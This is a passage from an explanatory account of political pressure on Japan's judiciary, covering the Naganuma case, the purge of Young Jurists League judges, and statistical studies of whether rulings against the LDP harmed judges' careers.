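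Unable to amend Article 9, the LDP reinterpreted it. The government held that the article banned only offensive forces and that Japan could therefore keep its armed forces, called the Self-Defense Forces. Their legality depended on whether judges accepted this argument. In March 1959 the Tokyo District Court held that the security treaty with the United States was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in December and held that Japan could pursue military policies for its own defense. But the case concerned an American air base, so a lower court could still argue that it did not settle whether the Self-Defense Forces were constitutional.

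Japanese politics grew much more violent in the late 1960s. In 1968 student radicals occupied the University of Tokyo and fought the police with bricks and petrol bombs. On 21 October that year, some 800,000 people marched through the capital. Ramseyer and Rasmusen count 1,100 people injured and two killed in fights between rival radical groups in a single year. By then, former student activists were becoming judges.

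The LDP already disliked some of the courts' rulings. Under Chief Justice Masatoshi Yokota, who served from 1966 to January 1969, the Supreme Court limited the criminal penalties for public employees who went on strike. Many lower-court judges, including League members, also issued progressive rulings. Shunsuke Sato's *Cabinet rejection of Supreme Court candidates in Japan* (2025) reports that LDP politicians called these decisions biased and the League "pro-Communist". In the spring of 1969 the party set up a committee to examine the courts.

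Kazuto Ishida, a career judge, became chief justice in January 1969 and held the post until May 1973. The cabinet appointed him, but the judiciary proposed him. According to an earlier article by Shunsuke Sato (2021), *Did the Cabinet Respect the Practice …?*, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had been considering Jiro Tanaka, a legal scholar on the Supreme Court, until Yokota recommended Ishida. The LDP therefore did not force Ishida on the courts, although it could have rejected him.

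### The Naganuma case and the Hiraga letter

The government planned a base for Nike anti-aircraft missiles in Naganuma, a farming community in Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Like Okinawa, Hokkaido was a center of protest against military bases during the Cold War. *Whose Peace?*, a study of lawsuits against the armed forces, describes how the noise of firing exercises there disturbed residents' lives and endangered their health.

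The Naganuma site was a protected forest, and the minister of agriculture lifted the protection so that building could start. Nearly 200 people sued, arguing that the Self-Defense Forces were unconstitutional and that a base for them could not justify lifting the protection. Most district courts assign cases more or less at random to prevent corruption, and this case went to Judge Shigeo Fukushima of the Sapporo District Court, a member of the League.

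In August 1969 Fukushima was about to decide whether to halt construction until the trial. Kenta Hiraga, the chief judge of his court and a former senior official of the Ministry of Justice, wrote to him suggesting that he respect the government's judgement and let construction continue. Fukushima ruled for the residents about a week later. The government appealed, and the Sapporo High Court reversed his order. The letter had meanwhile reached the press in September.

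No evidence has emerged that any politician asked Hiraga to write. Nishino (2006), in *裁判干渉論* ("On interference in trials"), thinks Hiraga probably did see the letter as advice from a senior colleague, since it was private and the Supreme Court had no part in it. Nishino still considers it interference, because a chief judge helps decide other judges' careers and so cannot give them merely friendly advice about a pending case. The letter threatened Fukushima's independence from senior judges, though the advice happened to favor the government.

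The courts disciplined Hiraga within weeks. The judges of the Sapporo District Court formally warned him in September 1969, and the Supreme Court then cautioned him and moved him to the Tokyo High Court. He was no longer a chief judge, but he had a post in the city where most judges want to work.

Fukushima's case took longer and involved politicians. In 1970 the government's lawyers asked the courts to take him off the Naganuma case because he belonged to the League, and the courts refused. That October a committee of Diet members, which decides whether to send judges to an impeachment trial, considered both men. It cleared Hiraga but only suspended Fukushima's prosecution, which implied that Fukushima had done wrong in letting the letter become public. The Sapporo High Court then cautioned him as well.

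The committee rarely finds fault with judges. Haley counts 8,928 complaints to it between 1948 and 2002, and it found grounds for impeachment in only twelve. In this case it treated the judge who received the letter more harshly than the one who wrote it. This is the clearest example in the conflict of politicians passing judgement on an individual judge, though they did it publicly and left him in office.

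### The League's members and Yasuaki Miyamoto

By 1969 Zenbōsha, an anti-communist publisher, had printed the names of judges who belonged to the League. The law barred judges from active political campaigning but not from joining a group like the League. Once the names were public, politicians and litigants could check whether a judge was a member, and League judges could no longer hope that their superiors didn't know.

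The General Secretariat started with its own staff, and early in 1970 its assistant judges who belonged to the League resigned their membership. In April the Secretary General, Seiichi Kishi, declared that judges should stay out of organisations with a political coloring because the public had to be able to trust their neutrality. Sato's 2021 article describes Kishi as Ishida's right-hand man in dealing with the League. Ishida himself told reporters that spring that avowed communists, like extreme militarists and anarchists, were poorly suited to be judges. In 1970 and 1971 the Secretariat also rejected several League members who had graduated from the Legal Training and Research Institute and applied to become judges, though it normally accepted most applicants.

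Yasuaki Miyamoto, an assistant judge and League member, was one of the two judges the judiciary is known to have refused to reappoint. When his first term ended in 1971, senior judges left his name off the list, and the cabinet appointed everyone on it. The omission ended his career as a judge. The constitution's safeguards against dismissal did not help him because his term had expired.

The Supreme Court gave no reason, and the law did not require one. The lack of a reason made the decision more frightening to other judges. If the Court had named an act of misconduct, they could have avoided it. Instead, every League member approaching the end of a term had to guess whether membership alone was enough to be denied another.

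According to Haley, other League judges stopped advancing. Some were sent to remote and minor posts while younger colleagues moved ahead of them, and a number quietly resigned. The episode became known as the "blue purge" because the League's Japanese name begins with the character for blue.

### Fukushima's ruling and later career

Fukushima stayed on the Naganuma case, and in September 1973 his three-judge panel held that the Self-Defense Forces were unconstitutional. Ramseyer and Rasmusen point out that he could have avoided the constitutional question by using any of several doctrines of administrative law.

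The higher courts avoided deciding whether the Self-Defense Forces were constitutional. In 1976 the Sapporo High Court reversed the ruling because, in its view, new flood-control works had removed the residents' legal interest in the forest. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in September 1982, so the government won without a final ruling on Article 9.

After the 1973 ruling, Fukushima spent some time in Tokyo and was then posted to small provincial cities. By 1989 he was 59 and had served in provincial family courts for twelve years in a row. He wrote an article for a national newspaper complaining that the Secretariat had held back his career, and resigned six years before he had to retire.

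Haley instead emphasises that Fukushima remained a judge for more than fifteen years after the ruling, and that the Secretariat put him forward for reappointment. Of the two judges who sat with him, Takao Inamori had average to good postings until he reached retirement age in 1996, and Tatsuki Inada was still on the bench, with decent assignments, when Haley wrote.

The Secretariat did not punish the other two judges on Fukushima's panel. Either may have disagreed with him, but Japanese trial panels don't publish their votes. Both were also junior to him, so the Secretariat may have held him chiefly responsible.

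Fukushima kept his job despite having declared the country's armed forces illegal, while Miyamoto, who was known for his League membership rather than for any comparable ruling, lost his. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Miyamoto's term ended at the height of the conflict and the League was no longer much of a threat by the end of the 1970s. Refusing to reappoint Fukushima would also have looked like punishment for a particular judgement, which is much harder to defend in public than a transfer.

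### Why the senior judges acted

Senior judges took almost all the decisions that damaged careers. They pressed members to leave the League, decided against reappointing Miyamoto and chose Fukushima's postings. Accounts differ on whether these judges acted for the party, for the courts or on their own convictions.

There is a good case that the judiciary's leaders acted for the party. LDP politicians had denounced the League, and the judiciary's leaders then moved against the same people. On 2 April 1971, at about the time Miyamoto lost his post, the cabinet promoted Kishi, who had run the campaign, to the Supreme Court. The seat had belonged to a former prosecutor. According to Sato's 2021 article, the Court expected prosecutors to accept Kishi because he defended the established order.

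The next month the cabinet replaced a retired justice from the private bar with a prosecutor, which cut the bar's seats from five to four. Japanese lawyers leaned to the left. According to the legal scholar David Law's summary in *Introduction* (2011), Repeta concluded that the cut was ideological and moved the Court to the right.

Tokuji Izumi, who ran the General Secretariat in the late 1990s and later sat on the Supreme Court, explains Ishida's purge of the League more sympathetically, as a way to deal with the LDP's attacks on the courts. Sato likewise argues that the cabinet wanted to intervene more directly in appointments, and that Ishida kept it out by making the Supreme Court more conservative himself and tightening control over the lower courts. Nishino reports a similar theory that the Supreme Court left Miyamoto off the list because it feared the cabinet would refuse to appoint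 him.

Such a refusal would have been a serious defeat for the Court. It had resisted open interference in 1948, when an upper-house committee began investigating criminal rulings that the committee thought too lenient. The Court protested so strongly that the Diet never tried again. But a protest would have been much less effective against the cabinet's power to appoint judges.

This defense of the senior judges is consistent with most of what the party's critics allege. If Ishida dropped Miyamoto to keep the cabinet out, Miyamoto still lost his post because LDP politicians objected to judges like him, and the court system kept control of personnel decisions by making the ones the party wanted. This is anticipated reaction, even if the people involved thought they were protecting the courts.

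Haley's explanation is a better defense of the LDP. He argues that senior judges had their own reasons to fear the young radicals and that most Japanese shared the senior judges' view. If he is right, the senior judges might have purged the League under any government that let them.

Ishida's willingness to oppose the cabinet gives Haley some support. Between 1971 and 1973 prosecutors repeatedly proposed Minoru Tsuda, a senior Ministry of Justice official, for the Supreme Court. The cabinet was prepared to appoint him, but Ishida's objections stopped it each time. The official grounds included seniority, but the two men had also clashed in 1959 over whether prosecutors should be paid as much as judges. Since Ishida could block the cabinet's choice of Tsuda, he might also have been able to protect Miyamoto if he had wanted to.

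But Tsuda's appointment had little ideological importance for the LDP. When a more political appointment came up in 1972, the cabinet rejected Yorihiro Naito, a high court president whom Ishida had recommended. Sato doubts the published explanations for the rejection and suggests that the LDP may have disliked Naito's politics. So Ishida's success in Tsuda's case does not show that the cabinet would have accepted Miyamoto.

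### What individual careers can prove

These cases showed that a judge could lose a career after offending the government or joining a disfavored association, and other judges could see this happen. Miyamoto's case is the strongest evidence because refusals to reappoint judges were so rare that chance can't explain his. It may also have made further refusals unnecessary, if other judges left the League or ruled more cautiously to avoid the same outcome.

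The cases are weak evidence, however, of how often judges suffered for their politics. Only one of about 230 League judges is known to have been refused reappointment. It is much harder to establish how many the Secretariat passed over, because three-year postings for some 2,000 career judges mean more than 600 transfers a year. Many of these transfers send judges to places they would rather not go, and some of those judges will have recently ruled against the government.

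A single career can be misleading, because one like Fukushima's could occur by chance. For a rough estimate, suppose that one posting in five is to a provincial family court and that the Secretariat assigns postings at random. One judge in 625 would then get four such postings in a row, for a total of twelve years. Among 2,000 judges, about three would have careers like Fukushima's without any political motive on the Secretariat's part.

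Fukushima was famous before his long run of family court postings began, so chance is a weaker explanation for his career than for that of a judge whom critics found by searching the records for bad careers. But Ramseyer and Rasmusen recall that whenever the left pointed to a judge with a ruined career, defenders of the courts could blame poor judgement or low ability as well as bad luck. Nobody could refute them from one case, because nobody knew what postings the same judge would have received after ruling the other way. The closest researchers could come was to compare judges of similar ability and seniority who differed in their politics, which required the records of several hundred careers.

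## Statistical studies of judges' careers

Ramseyer and Rasmusen collected those records in the 1990s. They took judges' postings from a Japanese directory that covers every judge trained after the war, and their rulings from a CD-ROM legal database that contains nearly all published post-war opinions. They identified League members from the names Zenbōsha printed in 1969.

Ramseyer and Rasmusen wrote articles on different kinds of ruling and brought the work together in a 2003 book, *Measuring Judicial Independence*. They conclude that politics did influence judges' careers, though discreetly and indirectly.

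### How the comparison works

Ramseyer and Rasmusen report the main tests in their 2001 article on why Japanese judges are so conservative. They followed each judge for ten years after a ruling in a politically sensitive case and recorded the shares of that decade spent in good and bad posts. Good posts were chief judge, division chief and other administrative jobs. Bad posts were those in branch offices, except a fairly desirable one in Hachioji, in suburban Tokyo. A judge with four years as a division chief, two in a branch office and four in ordinary trial work would score 0.4 for good posts and 0.2 for bad ones.

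They then used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant:

share of decade in good posts = a + b × ruling + c × controls + error

The ruling variable is 1 if the judge decided against the LDP's position and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the estimated difference in career outcomes between a judge who ruled against the LDP and one who did not, when the two are alike in everything the controls capture.

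The controls stand in for seniority, ability, effort and politics. They include the years since the judge left the Legal Training and Research Institute, the number of times the judge failed its entrance examination, and whether the judge attended the University of Tokyo or Kyoto University. Others are the number of opinions the judge published per year, a first posting to the Tokyo District Court, and League membership. The most useful controls are the shares of the previous decade that the judge spent in good and bad posts. If a judge was already working in branch offices before the ruling, more years there afterwards don't show a penalty.

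Those of these controls that made a clear difference did so in the expected direction. Judges from the two top universities and those who published more opinions tended to get better posts. The courts rewarded talent and hard work, as their defenders maintain.

Many judges spent either none or all of the decade in good posts, and ordinary regression handles such limits badly. Ramseyer and Rasmusen therefore used tobit regression, which assumes that each judge has an underlying score, or latent variable, that can fall below 0 or rise above 1 even though the share of time in good posts cannot. Two judges with underlying scores of −0.1 and −0.5 would both have spent no time in good posts. A tobit coefficient measures the change in the underlying score, so it usually overstates the change in the share of time a judge actually spent in good posts.

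### Rulings on the armed forces

Ramseyer and Rasmusen found 25 district court rulings on Article 9, three of which held the Self-Defense Forces or American bases unconstitutional. They had adequate career records for 47 of the judges involved, five of whom had taken part in a ruling against the military.

The coefficient for good posts was −0.397. Since 1 stands for a whole decade, this means about four fewer years in good posts on the underlying scale. Multiplying the coefficient by the share of observations between the two limits, 34 out of 50, gives a rough estimate in actual time of about 2.7 fewer years. Three judges ruled twice and each count as two observations.

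The standard error was 0.223, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval, on the underlying scale, from 8.3 fewer years to 0.4 more. The data are therefore compatible with a severe career penalty and, just barely, with none. Judges who ruled against the military spent no more time in branch offices than the others. The authors point out that the General Secretariat can punish judges by assigning them to branch offices or by withholding administrative posts, and they admit they have no theory of when it would do which.

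The control for earlier posts is weak in this test. Half the observations come from judges with eleven years of seniority or less, while a judge typically waits about twenty-two years to become a division chief. At least half had held no good post before the ruling, and most were too junior to have had much chance of one, so their earlier records are a poor guide to how their careers would have gone if they had ruled the other way.

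Because panel votes are secret, the study may understate any penalty. If one of the five judges privately voted for the government and the Secretariat knew it, the study still counts that judge as having ruled against the military. The result also held without the three observations that fitted the regression worst, so it does not depend on one or two extraordinary careers.

### Rulings on electoral districts

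Malapportionment, the drawing of districts so that some votes count for more than others, is a more revealing test because the LDP's interests changed. In the 1960s farm families moved to the cities while the districts stayed much the same, which helped the LDP because it relied on rural voters. The party's leaders gradually concluded that it would have to appeal to urban consumers instead, but rural members of the Diet resisted because they stood to lose their seats.

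The Supreme Court also changed its position on the districts, having at first rejected challenges to them. In *Kurokawa v. Chiba*, the plaintiffs complained that some votes counted five times as heavily as others. A high court ruled on the case in 1974, and the Supreme Court held the districts unconstitutional later that decade. It did so again in 1985 in *Kanao v. Hiroshima*, which a high court had decided in 1984. Ramseyer and Rasmusen argue that these rulings helped the LDP's leaders, who would otherwise have struggled to make their own members redraw the districts.

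If the Secretariat punished judges for defying the party, the penalty should have disappeared once the party's leaders wanted new districts, but if it punished them for any interference in elections, the penalty should have continued.

The sample of election cases covers 89 judges and 69 rulings, 54 on national elections and 15 on local ones. Most electoral challenges start in a high court, so these judges had an average of twenty-three years' seniority. Their earlier careers are therefore more informative than those of the judges in the Article 9 cases.

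The seven judges who struck down national districts before 1984 spent more of the next decade in branch offices (coefficient 0.607, standard error 0.271). Judges who did so from 1984 onwards showed no sign of a penalty (coefficient −0.173, standard error 0.204). Pooling the rulings from both periods showed no effect.

The estimate for rulings before 1974 is much larger, at 1.36. Taken literally, that would be more than thirteen extra years in branch offices within a ten-year period, which is possible only on the underlying scale. The estimate comes from two observations, and the authors do not base their argument on it. But the same two observations are included in the pre-1984 result and may account for much of it. The study does not separately estimate outcomes for the five judges who struck down districts between 1974 and 1984, when the party was changing its mind.

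The timing fits the authors' theory, but a Secretariat that enforced the Supreme Court's precedents and cared nothing about the LDP could have produced the same pattern. The authors' dividing lines are the dates of court cases, not of decisions within the LDP. A judge who struck down a district map before the Supreme Court changed its position was departing from its precedents, while a judge who did so afterwards was following them.

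Judges did worse if the Supreme Court reversed their rulings against the districts. They spent more time in branch offices (coefficient 0.980) and less in good posts (coefficient −0.380). Ramseyer and Rasmusen found no significant penalty when the Court reversed a ruling in favor of the districts, which would suggest that reversal hurt only judges on the wrong political side. However, their data contain only about one such case.

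### Injunctions against national and local government

Ramseyer and Rasmusen examined every published request for a preliminary injunction in administrative cases from 1961 to 1970. Such an injunction stops the government from doing something until a lawsuit ends. They found 130 judges, 42 of whom had granted at least one injunction against the national government. They located only five rulings in which a higher court reversed an injunction, so these cases help to separate the effect of politics on judges' careers from the effect of being reversed.

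They expected judges' careers to suffer for blocking national agencies but not local ones. LDP leaders controlled the national ministries and could tell an agency to drop a policy they disliked, so a judge who blocked a national policy was probably blocking something the party wanted. The party's hold on local government was slipping, and by 1975 only 12.5 percent of mayors had run solely as LDP candidates, so an injunction against a city could well block a Socialist policy.

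Each injunction a judge issued against the national government was associated with a drop of 0.119 in the share of the next decade the judge spent in good posts, or a little over a year. Judges who refused such requests spent more time in good posts and less in branch offices. Decisions for or against local governments made no significant difference. The paper concludes that the Secretariat did not oppose bold judges in general, since it did not seem to mind boldness toward cities and prefectures.

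The evidence that the effect differs between national and local cases is weak, even though only one of the two effects is statistically significant. The coefficient for local injunctions was −0.003, so the two estimates differ by 0.116. If they are roughly independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.086, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

After 1970 judges granted far fewer injunctions. The study found only 20 published district court rulings that granted one between 1971 and 1980, and 17 between 1981 and 1997. It describes the decline as a reasonable response to the career penalty, which would make it a case of anticipated reaction. But the number would also have fallen if fewer plaintiffs had asked for injunctions, or if their cases had been weaker.

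### Canvassing, acquittals and taxes

Japan's ban on door-to-door canvassing in elections hurts challengers more than incumbents, who get free media coverage, and the LDP had the most incumbents. An earlier study, *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes* (Ramseyer and Rasmusen 1997), compared 37 judges who upheld the ban with nine who held that it violated freedom of expression. The nine spent an average of half the following decade in branch offices, compared with a tenth for the others. One of the nine, Haruhiko Abe, ruled against the ban in 1968 and had spent eleven years in branch offices by 1990.

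However, the two groups were different before they ruled. The nine held much worse posts, and five of them belonged to the League, compared with about one in seven of the others. The regression for branch offices adjusted for earlier time in those offices and for the number of opinions a judge published, but not for League membership. It therefore can't show whether the Secretariat was reacting to the ruling or to political views it already knew about. On broader measures of quality and location, the nine judges' posts improved. The authors suspect this was because the judges' careers had been so bad that they could hardly get worse.

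The same article also tested whether ruling against the government in general affected judges' careers. It covered every published labor, administrative, tax and criminal decision in which 54 judges who joined in 1965 had ruled on a dispute with the government. Judges who ruled against the government more often between 1975 and 1984 worked in less attractive cities in the 1980s, but did not hold significantly worse posts. When the test recorded only whether a judge had made any such ruling, the posts were worse but the locations were not. The article calls this a puzzle and attributes it mainly to noise in a small sample. Even a firm result would not have shown a bias towards the LDP, since officials of any party prefer to win their cases.

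Acquittals also appear to have hurt judges' careers. *Ramseyer-Rasmusen Judicial Independence Book* (2006), the authors' web page about their book, summarises a separate study of 321 judges who published an opinion in a criminal case in 1976 or 1979. A judge who acquitted a defendant when sitting alone spent an extra year and a half in branch offices over the next decade. A judge whose acquittal was reversed by a higher court spent an extra two years there, while a judge whose conviction was reversed suffered no substantial penalty.

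When Ramseyer and Rasmusen looked at the individual cases behind this result, they found that the judges had done more than decide that the police had arrested the wrong person. Some had acquitted Communist candidates of breaking election law, on constitutional grounds, and others had acquitted demonstrators accused of beating a police officer. These cases suggest a bias towards a party rather than towards prosecutors, although this depends on Ramseyer and Rasmusen's own reading of which cases were political.

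Tax disputes gave a different result. In 1994 the government won 94 percent of the 154 tax cases that district courts decided, and some Japanese observers suspected that it controlled the judges. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1998) tested this in a draft article, *Why the Japanese Taxpayer Always Loses*, using data on 179 judges who had published tax rulings in 1976 or 1979. About a third had ruled at least partly for a taxpayer, and they later got posts as good as the other judges did.

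The study considers whether fear could explain this. If judges expected punishment for any serious ruling against the tax office, they would make only trivial ones, and nobody would need to be punished. The study rejects this explanation because judges in other kinds of cases plainly did risk their careers, and because some of the tax rulings were far from trivial. A better explanation is that the LDP did not need biased judges to raise revenue, since it could change the tax law. Fair judges were also somewhat useful to the party because they could keep tax officials in line.

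Reversal hurt the careers of tax judges in this sample, whichever side they had favored. Judges who were reversed spent more time in branch offices and less in good posts. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (1999) conclude in the published version of *Why the Japanese Taxpayer Always Loses* that the government cared more about accurate rulings than favorable ones.

A second sample in the draft weakens that conclusion. Among 284 judges whose tax rulings had gone to appeal, there was no significant penalty for reversal in either direction. The clearest difference was that judges who ruled for a taxpayer and were upheld on appeal spent less time in branch offices than other judges. The finding that ordinary rulings against the government did not harm judges' careers is therefore more secure than the finding that mistakes did.

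### Small samples and rival causes

The four main results of the 2001 article vary in strength. The League result in the last row concerns how long judges waited for promotion, not how they ruled.

| Group of judges | Judges studied | Number in the group | Outcome | Coefficient (standard error) | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held the military unconstitutional | 47 | 5 | Share of decade in good posts | −0.397 (0.223) | 1.78 |
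| Struck down national districts before 1984 | 89 | 7 | Share of decade in branch offices | +0.607 (0.271) | 2.24 |
| Granted injunctions against the national government | 130 | 42 | Share of decade in good posts, per injunction | −0.119 (0.070) | 1.70 |
| Belonged to the Young Jurists League | 501 | 140 | Years until division chief | +0.919 (0.538) | 1.71 |

Ramseyer and Rasmusen used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. In these tests, a result is significant at the 5 percent level if the estimate is at least about 1.65 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. This choice is defensible because they had predicted that rulings against the LDP would harm careers. But under the more common two-tailed test, only the result on electoral districts would be significant at that level.

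They also repeated each regression using two logarithmic forms, which give less weight to extreme values. The result on electoral districts held in both. The Article 9 result lost significance in one form, and the League result lost it in both. In the regression on injunctions and good posts, at least one of the main results changed in each form. So the findings often depend on the mathematical form that a career penalty is assumed to take, and the theory does not specify that form.

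Another weakness is that each kind of ruling was tested for a penalty in two outcomes, good posts and branch offices, and usually only one of the two showed a penalty. If there were no real penalties and the two outcomes were independent, one-tailed tests would still find at least one nearly 10 percent of the time.

The best argument against chance is that the results agree with one another, with a penalty found in every kind of politically sensitive case studied. If the tests were independent, three false results, each with a probability of about 10 percent, would occur together only about once in a thousand times. The real probability is higher, because the tests share the same measures and researchers make many small choices in their analysis. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole set.

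They also reply to the objection that judges who defied the party might have been less able or harder to work with. The regressions control for a judge's posts before the ruling, so such a weakness would matter only if it began to affect the judge's career around the time of the ruling. This reply is more convincing for the senior judges in the electoral cases than for the junior ones in the Article 9 cases, whose abilities the Secretariat was still assessing.

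Another problem is that a known penalty should deter judges from defying the party, which would leave only unusual ones to study. The authors answer that most of the dissenting rulings date from the 1960s and 1970s, when judges could not yet be sure of the consequences, and that some judges will not give up a principle for a promotion. If that is right, the results describe the penalties from which later judges learned to be careful. They are less informative about the 1980s and after, when few judges still took the risk.

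Reversal on appeal remains the most serious alternative explanation for the results in the Article 9 and electoral cases. The paper accepts that some of those judges were reversed and that reversals can hurt careers. It uses the injunction cases to show that judges suffered without being reversed. This is a fair reply, but it depends heavily on an estimate that is only just significant in a one-tailed test.

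### League members and promotion

The tests of League membership avoid some of these problems because they involve many more judges and don't depend on how anyone decided a case. The 1997 study covered 276 judges hired between 1961 and 1965 who were still serving in 1990. About 35 percent had belonged to the League.

League members started their careers in posts as good as those of other judges, as one would expect if the Secretariat learned their names only in 1969. By the 1980s they held less prestigious posts than comparable colleagues, though not in less attractive cities. This pattern suggests that the Secretariat wanted to keep leftists out of positions of authority but didn't mind them living in Tokyo.

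The difference was modest. Ramseyer and Rasmusen scored judges on a four-point scale for their postings in the 1980s, from 0 for those who spent at least three years in branch offices or summary courts to 3 for those who spent at least three years in administrative jobs. They calculated that League membership would have lowered one fairly typical judge's expected score from 1.84 to 1.63, without changing the most likely category.

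League members' disadvantage also appears only after adjusting for ability. They had generally passed the Institute's examination at a younger age than their classmates, which suggests that they were more talented or more determined. An earlier, simpler comparison had found no discrimination because League members' careers were about as good as other judges'. The authors argue that such able judges should have done better than average, so their average careers were a sign that something had held them back.

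The study found little evidence that the Secretariat drove League members out in large numbers. Of the 97 judges from these classes who resigned before 1990, 32 percent were members, about the same share as among those who stayed.

The 2001 article examines how long 501 judges hired between 1959 and 1968 took to become division chiefs. League members took about 0.9 years longer than comparable judges. The same researchers' earlier survey for a professional journal, which also adjusted for sex and for a first posting to a branch office, found a delay of one year. Women waited almost three and a half years longer than similarly qualified men, so on this measure the courts treated women much worse than they treated the left.

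In a 1999 working paper, Ramseyer and Rasmusen wrote that leftist judges earned lower salaries. But individual judges' pay is confidential, and they had no salary data. They used promotion to division chief as a stand-in for pay, because some observers believe that a judge must reach step 3 of the pay scale before getting that post. Their conclusion about pay is therefore only as reliable as the link between promotion and pay.

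The result plausibly loses significance in logarithmic form because logarithms reduce the influence of very long delays, treating the difference between 20 and 22 years as equal to the difference between 30 and 33. Ramseyer and Rasmusen accept that the original result may come from a small number of League members who waited exceptionally long. That would be consistent with the Secretariat punishing a few prominent members and leaving the rest alone, but it would not be a general slowdown for 140 judges.

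The tax study is a further reason for caution. In its combined sample, League members had spent more time in branch offices than comparable judges in the decade before their tax rulings. In the larger appeals sample, members spent less time there than comparable judges in the decade after. Only about 6 percent of that sample belonged to the League, so the result may mean little, but it does not fit a lasting penalty.

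### Fukumoto and Masuyama's re-analysis

The most direct challenge to the League result came from two political scientists in Japan, Fukumoto and Masuyama (2015). In *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered*, they corrected Ramseyer and Rasmusen's data and reanalysed it using both the original method and their own. They concluded that the courts did not discriminate against leftist judges in the timing of promotion.

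The critics' main objection concerns judges who had not become division chiefs. Some had died or retired first, and others were still too early in their careers. The original method could not handle these cases properly, and it assumed that every judge would eventually reach the post.

According to its Appendix B, the 2001 article dropped 164 judges who left or died without the post before about their twentieth year. It kept another 83 who left or died without it after twenty years, and treated the date of departure as the date of promotion. The article argued that this second step could only hide discrimination, because these judges' true waiting time must have been longer and a relatively high share of them, 33.7 percent, belonged to the League.

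That argument holds only if all of them would have become division chiefs had they stayed. If some never would have, the method counts their retirements as late promotions. An example with invented numbers shows how this could create a false delay.

Suppose there are 100 League members and 100 other judges. In each group, 90 become division chiefs after exactly 21 years and ten never do. The ten unpromoted League members stay until year 30, while the ten unpromoted judges in the other group leave for private practice in year 15. The original method counts the ten League members as promoted in year 30, which raises their group's average wait to 21.9 years. It excludes the ten who left, so the other group's average stays at 21. League members then appear to wait 0.9 years longer, although both groups had the same chance of promotion and the judges who were promoted waited equally long.

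The real data point in the same direction as this example. Among judges who left without the post, League members made up 33.7 percent of those who left late but only 23.8 percent of those who left early. This does not prove that the method produced the whole delay, but it shows that how the method handles departures could matter as much as how League members were treated.

Survival analysis is designed for data like these, in which some judges leave before they are promoted. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some leave a trial early. For judges, it estimates the chance of promotion in each year among those still waiting. If 50 judges are waiting at the start of year 20 and 10 become division chiefs that year, the rate is 20 percent. A judge who resigns in year 15 counts as waiting until then and is left out afterward, so the researcher does not have to drop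 that judge entirely or invent a promotion date.

Fukumoto and Masuyama dealt with two further complications. One is left truncation, in which people enter a sample only after surviving for some time, so those who left earlier are missing. The other is a split population, in which some people never experience the event being studied. Their model therefore estimates separately whether a judge ever becomes a division chief and how long it takes.

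They also used matching, which compares each League member with non-members who have similar observed characteristics, rather than relying on one equation for all judges. The League result had proved sensitive to the form of the equation, and matching reduces that risk. It can't adjust for differences that the data do not record, such as a judge's temperament.

This work leaves little support for the claim that League members waited longer for promotion. The original estimate was significant only in a one-tailed test, and it disappeared when the analysis used logarithms or better accounted for the judges who left. But the Secretariat could have discriminated in another way, by keeping some members from ever becoming division chiefs.

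The figures in the 2001 article show no obvious sign of that either. Of the 247 judges who left or died without the post, about 67 (27 percent) were League members, roughly the same share as among the other 418 judges in the sample. But these raw figures don't adjust for ability, and the sample leaves out some of the most successful judges, few of whom belonged to the League, so they can't rule out a penalty for members who were better qualified than their colleagues.

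The re-analysis of League membership changes which part of the evidence deserves more confidence, but it does not overturn the tests based on rulings, which use other samples and a different outcome. The largest sample had seemed to make up for the small numbers in the Article 9 and electoral cases. Without it, the statistical case for political penalties depends mainly on a few dozen judges who openly ruled against the government and on the 1997 finding about the posts League members held in the 1980s.

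### Judges who halted nuclear reactors

Disputes over nuclear power have raised the same suspicions more recently. In May 2014 Hideaki Higuchi, a judge at the Fukui District Court, ruled against restarting two reactors at the Ohi power plant, when the LDP government wanted reactors running again. In April 2015 the Secretariat moved him to the Nagoya Family Court. He was allowed to finish a second case, and that month he blocked the restart of two reactors at the Takahama plant. Other judges at Fukui lifted the order in December.

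Higuchi had been in Fukui for about three years, the normal length of a posting, and was close to retirement, so his move to a family court may not have been a punishment, though it looks like one. The Secretariat also let him decide the Takahama case when it could have given it to his successor. A fair test of whether judges are punished for halting reactors would have to compare those who did so with judges of similar seniority who let reactors run, but very few judges have halted one.

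## Did politicians control the judges, or did judges control themselves?

Career records show that the General Secretariat treated some judges better than others, but they don't show whom it wanted to please. Senior judges decided all the postings in the statistics, and Haley argues that they followed their own views rather than the LDP's.

### A bureaucracy that runs itself

Charles Kades, the American lawyer who chaired the committee that drafted Japan's constitution in February 1946, warned that the proposed Supreme Court "might develop into a judicial oligarchy". The committee responded by letting the cabinet appoint all judges and letting voters remove Supreme Court justices. In practice, according to Haley, cabinets have largely left the choice of judges to the legal profession. He thinks Kades's fear partly came true, but he sees little harm in it because Japanese judges have little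 coercive power.

Haley's case rests partly on the judges' honesty. He found only one judge since 1948 who lost office after a conviction for taking a benefit in return for a favor. A lawyer had treated the judge to a game of golf and later became the trustee in a bankruptcy. The public also trusts judges much more than politicians. In a 1995 poll by the *Yomiuri* newspaper, trust in the courts was about five times as high as trust in the Diet, and the prime minister came last. Haley concludes that voters would not let politicians interfere with the courts.

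The poll is better evidence of the courts' reputation than of their independence. People may trust the courts because of how judges handle ordinary lawsuits. Judges are appointed in secret, so few voters could have known whether politicians influenced the choices.

### Who writes the lists

Haley's stronger evidence is that the Supreme Court picks the names for lower court appointments. An early American draft of the constitution would have given the cabinet at least four candidates for each vacancy on the lower courts, and a later draft at least two. Foote (2011), in *The Supreme Court and the Push for Transparency in Lower Court Appointments*, reports that little of that choice survived. By custom, the Supreme Court sends the cabinet one more name than there are posts to fill and puts a red circle next to each name it wants. For 65 posts, it would send 66 names and circle 65.

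The cabinet did not make the rare decisions to deny a judge reappointment either. Foote counts three denials between 1970 and 2002, one more than Haley knew of. Neither count includes judges who stopped seeking reappointment after a private warning. The Supreme Court told a government reform council in 2001 that it customarily advised judges in advance if their prospects were poor, so a formal denial happened only when a judge ignored the advice.

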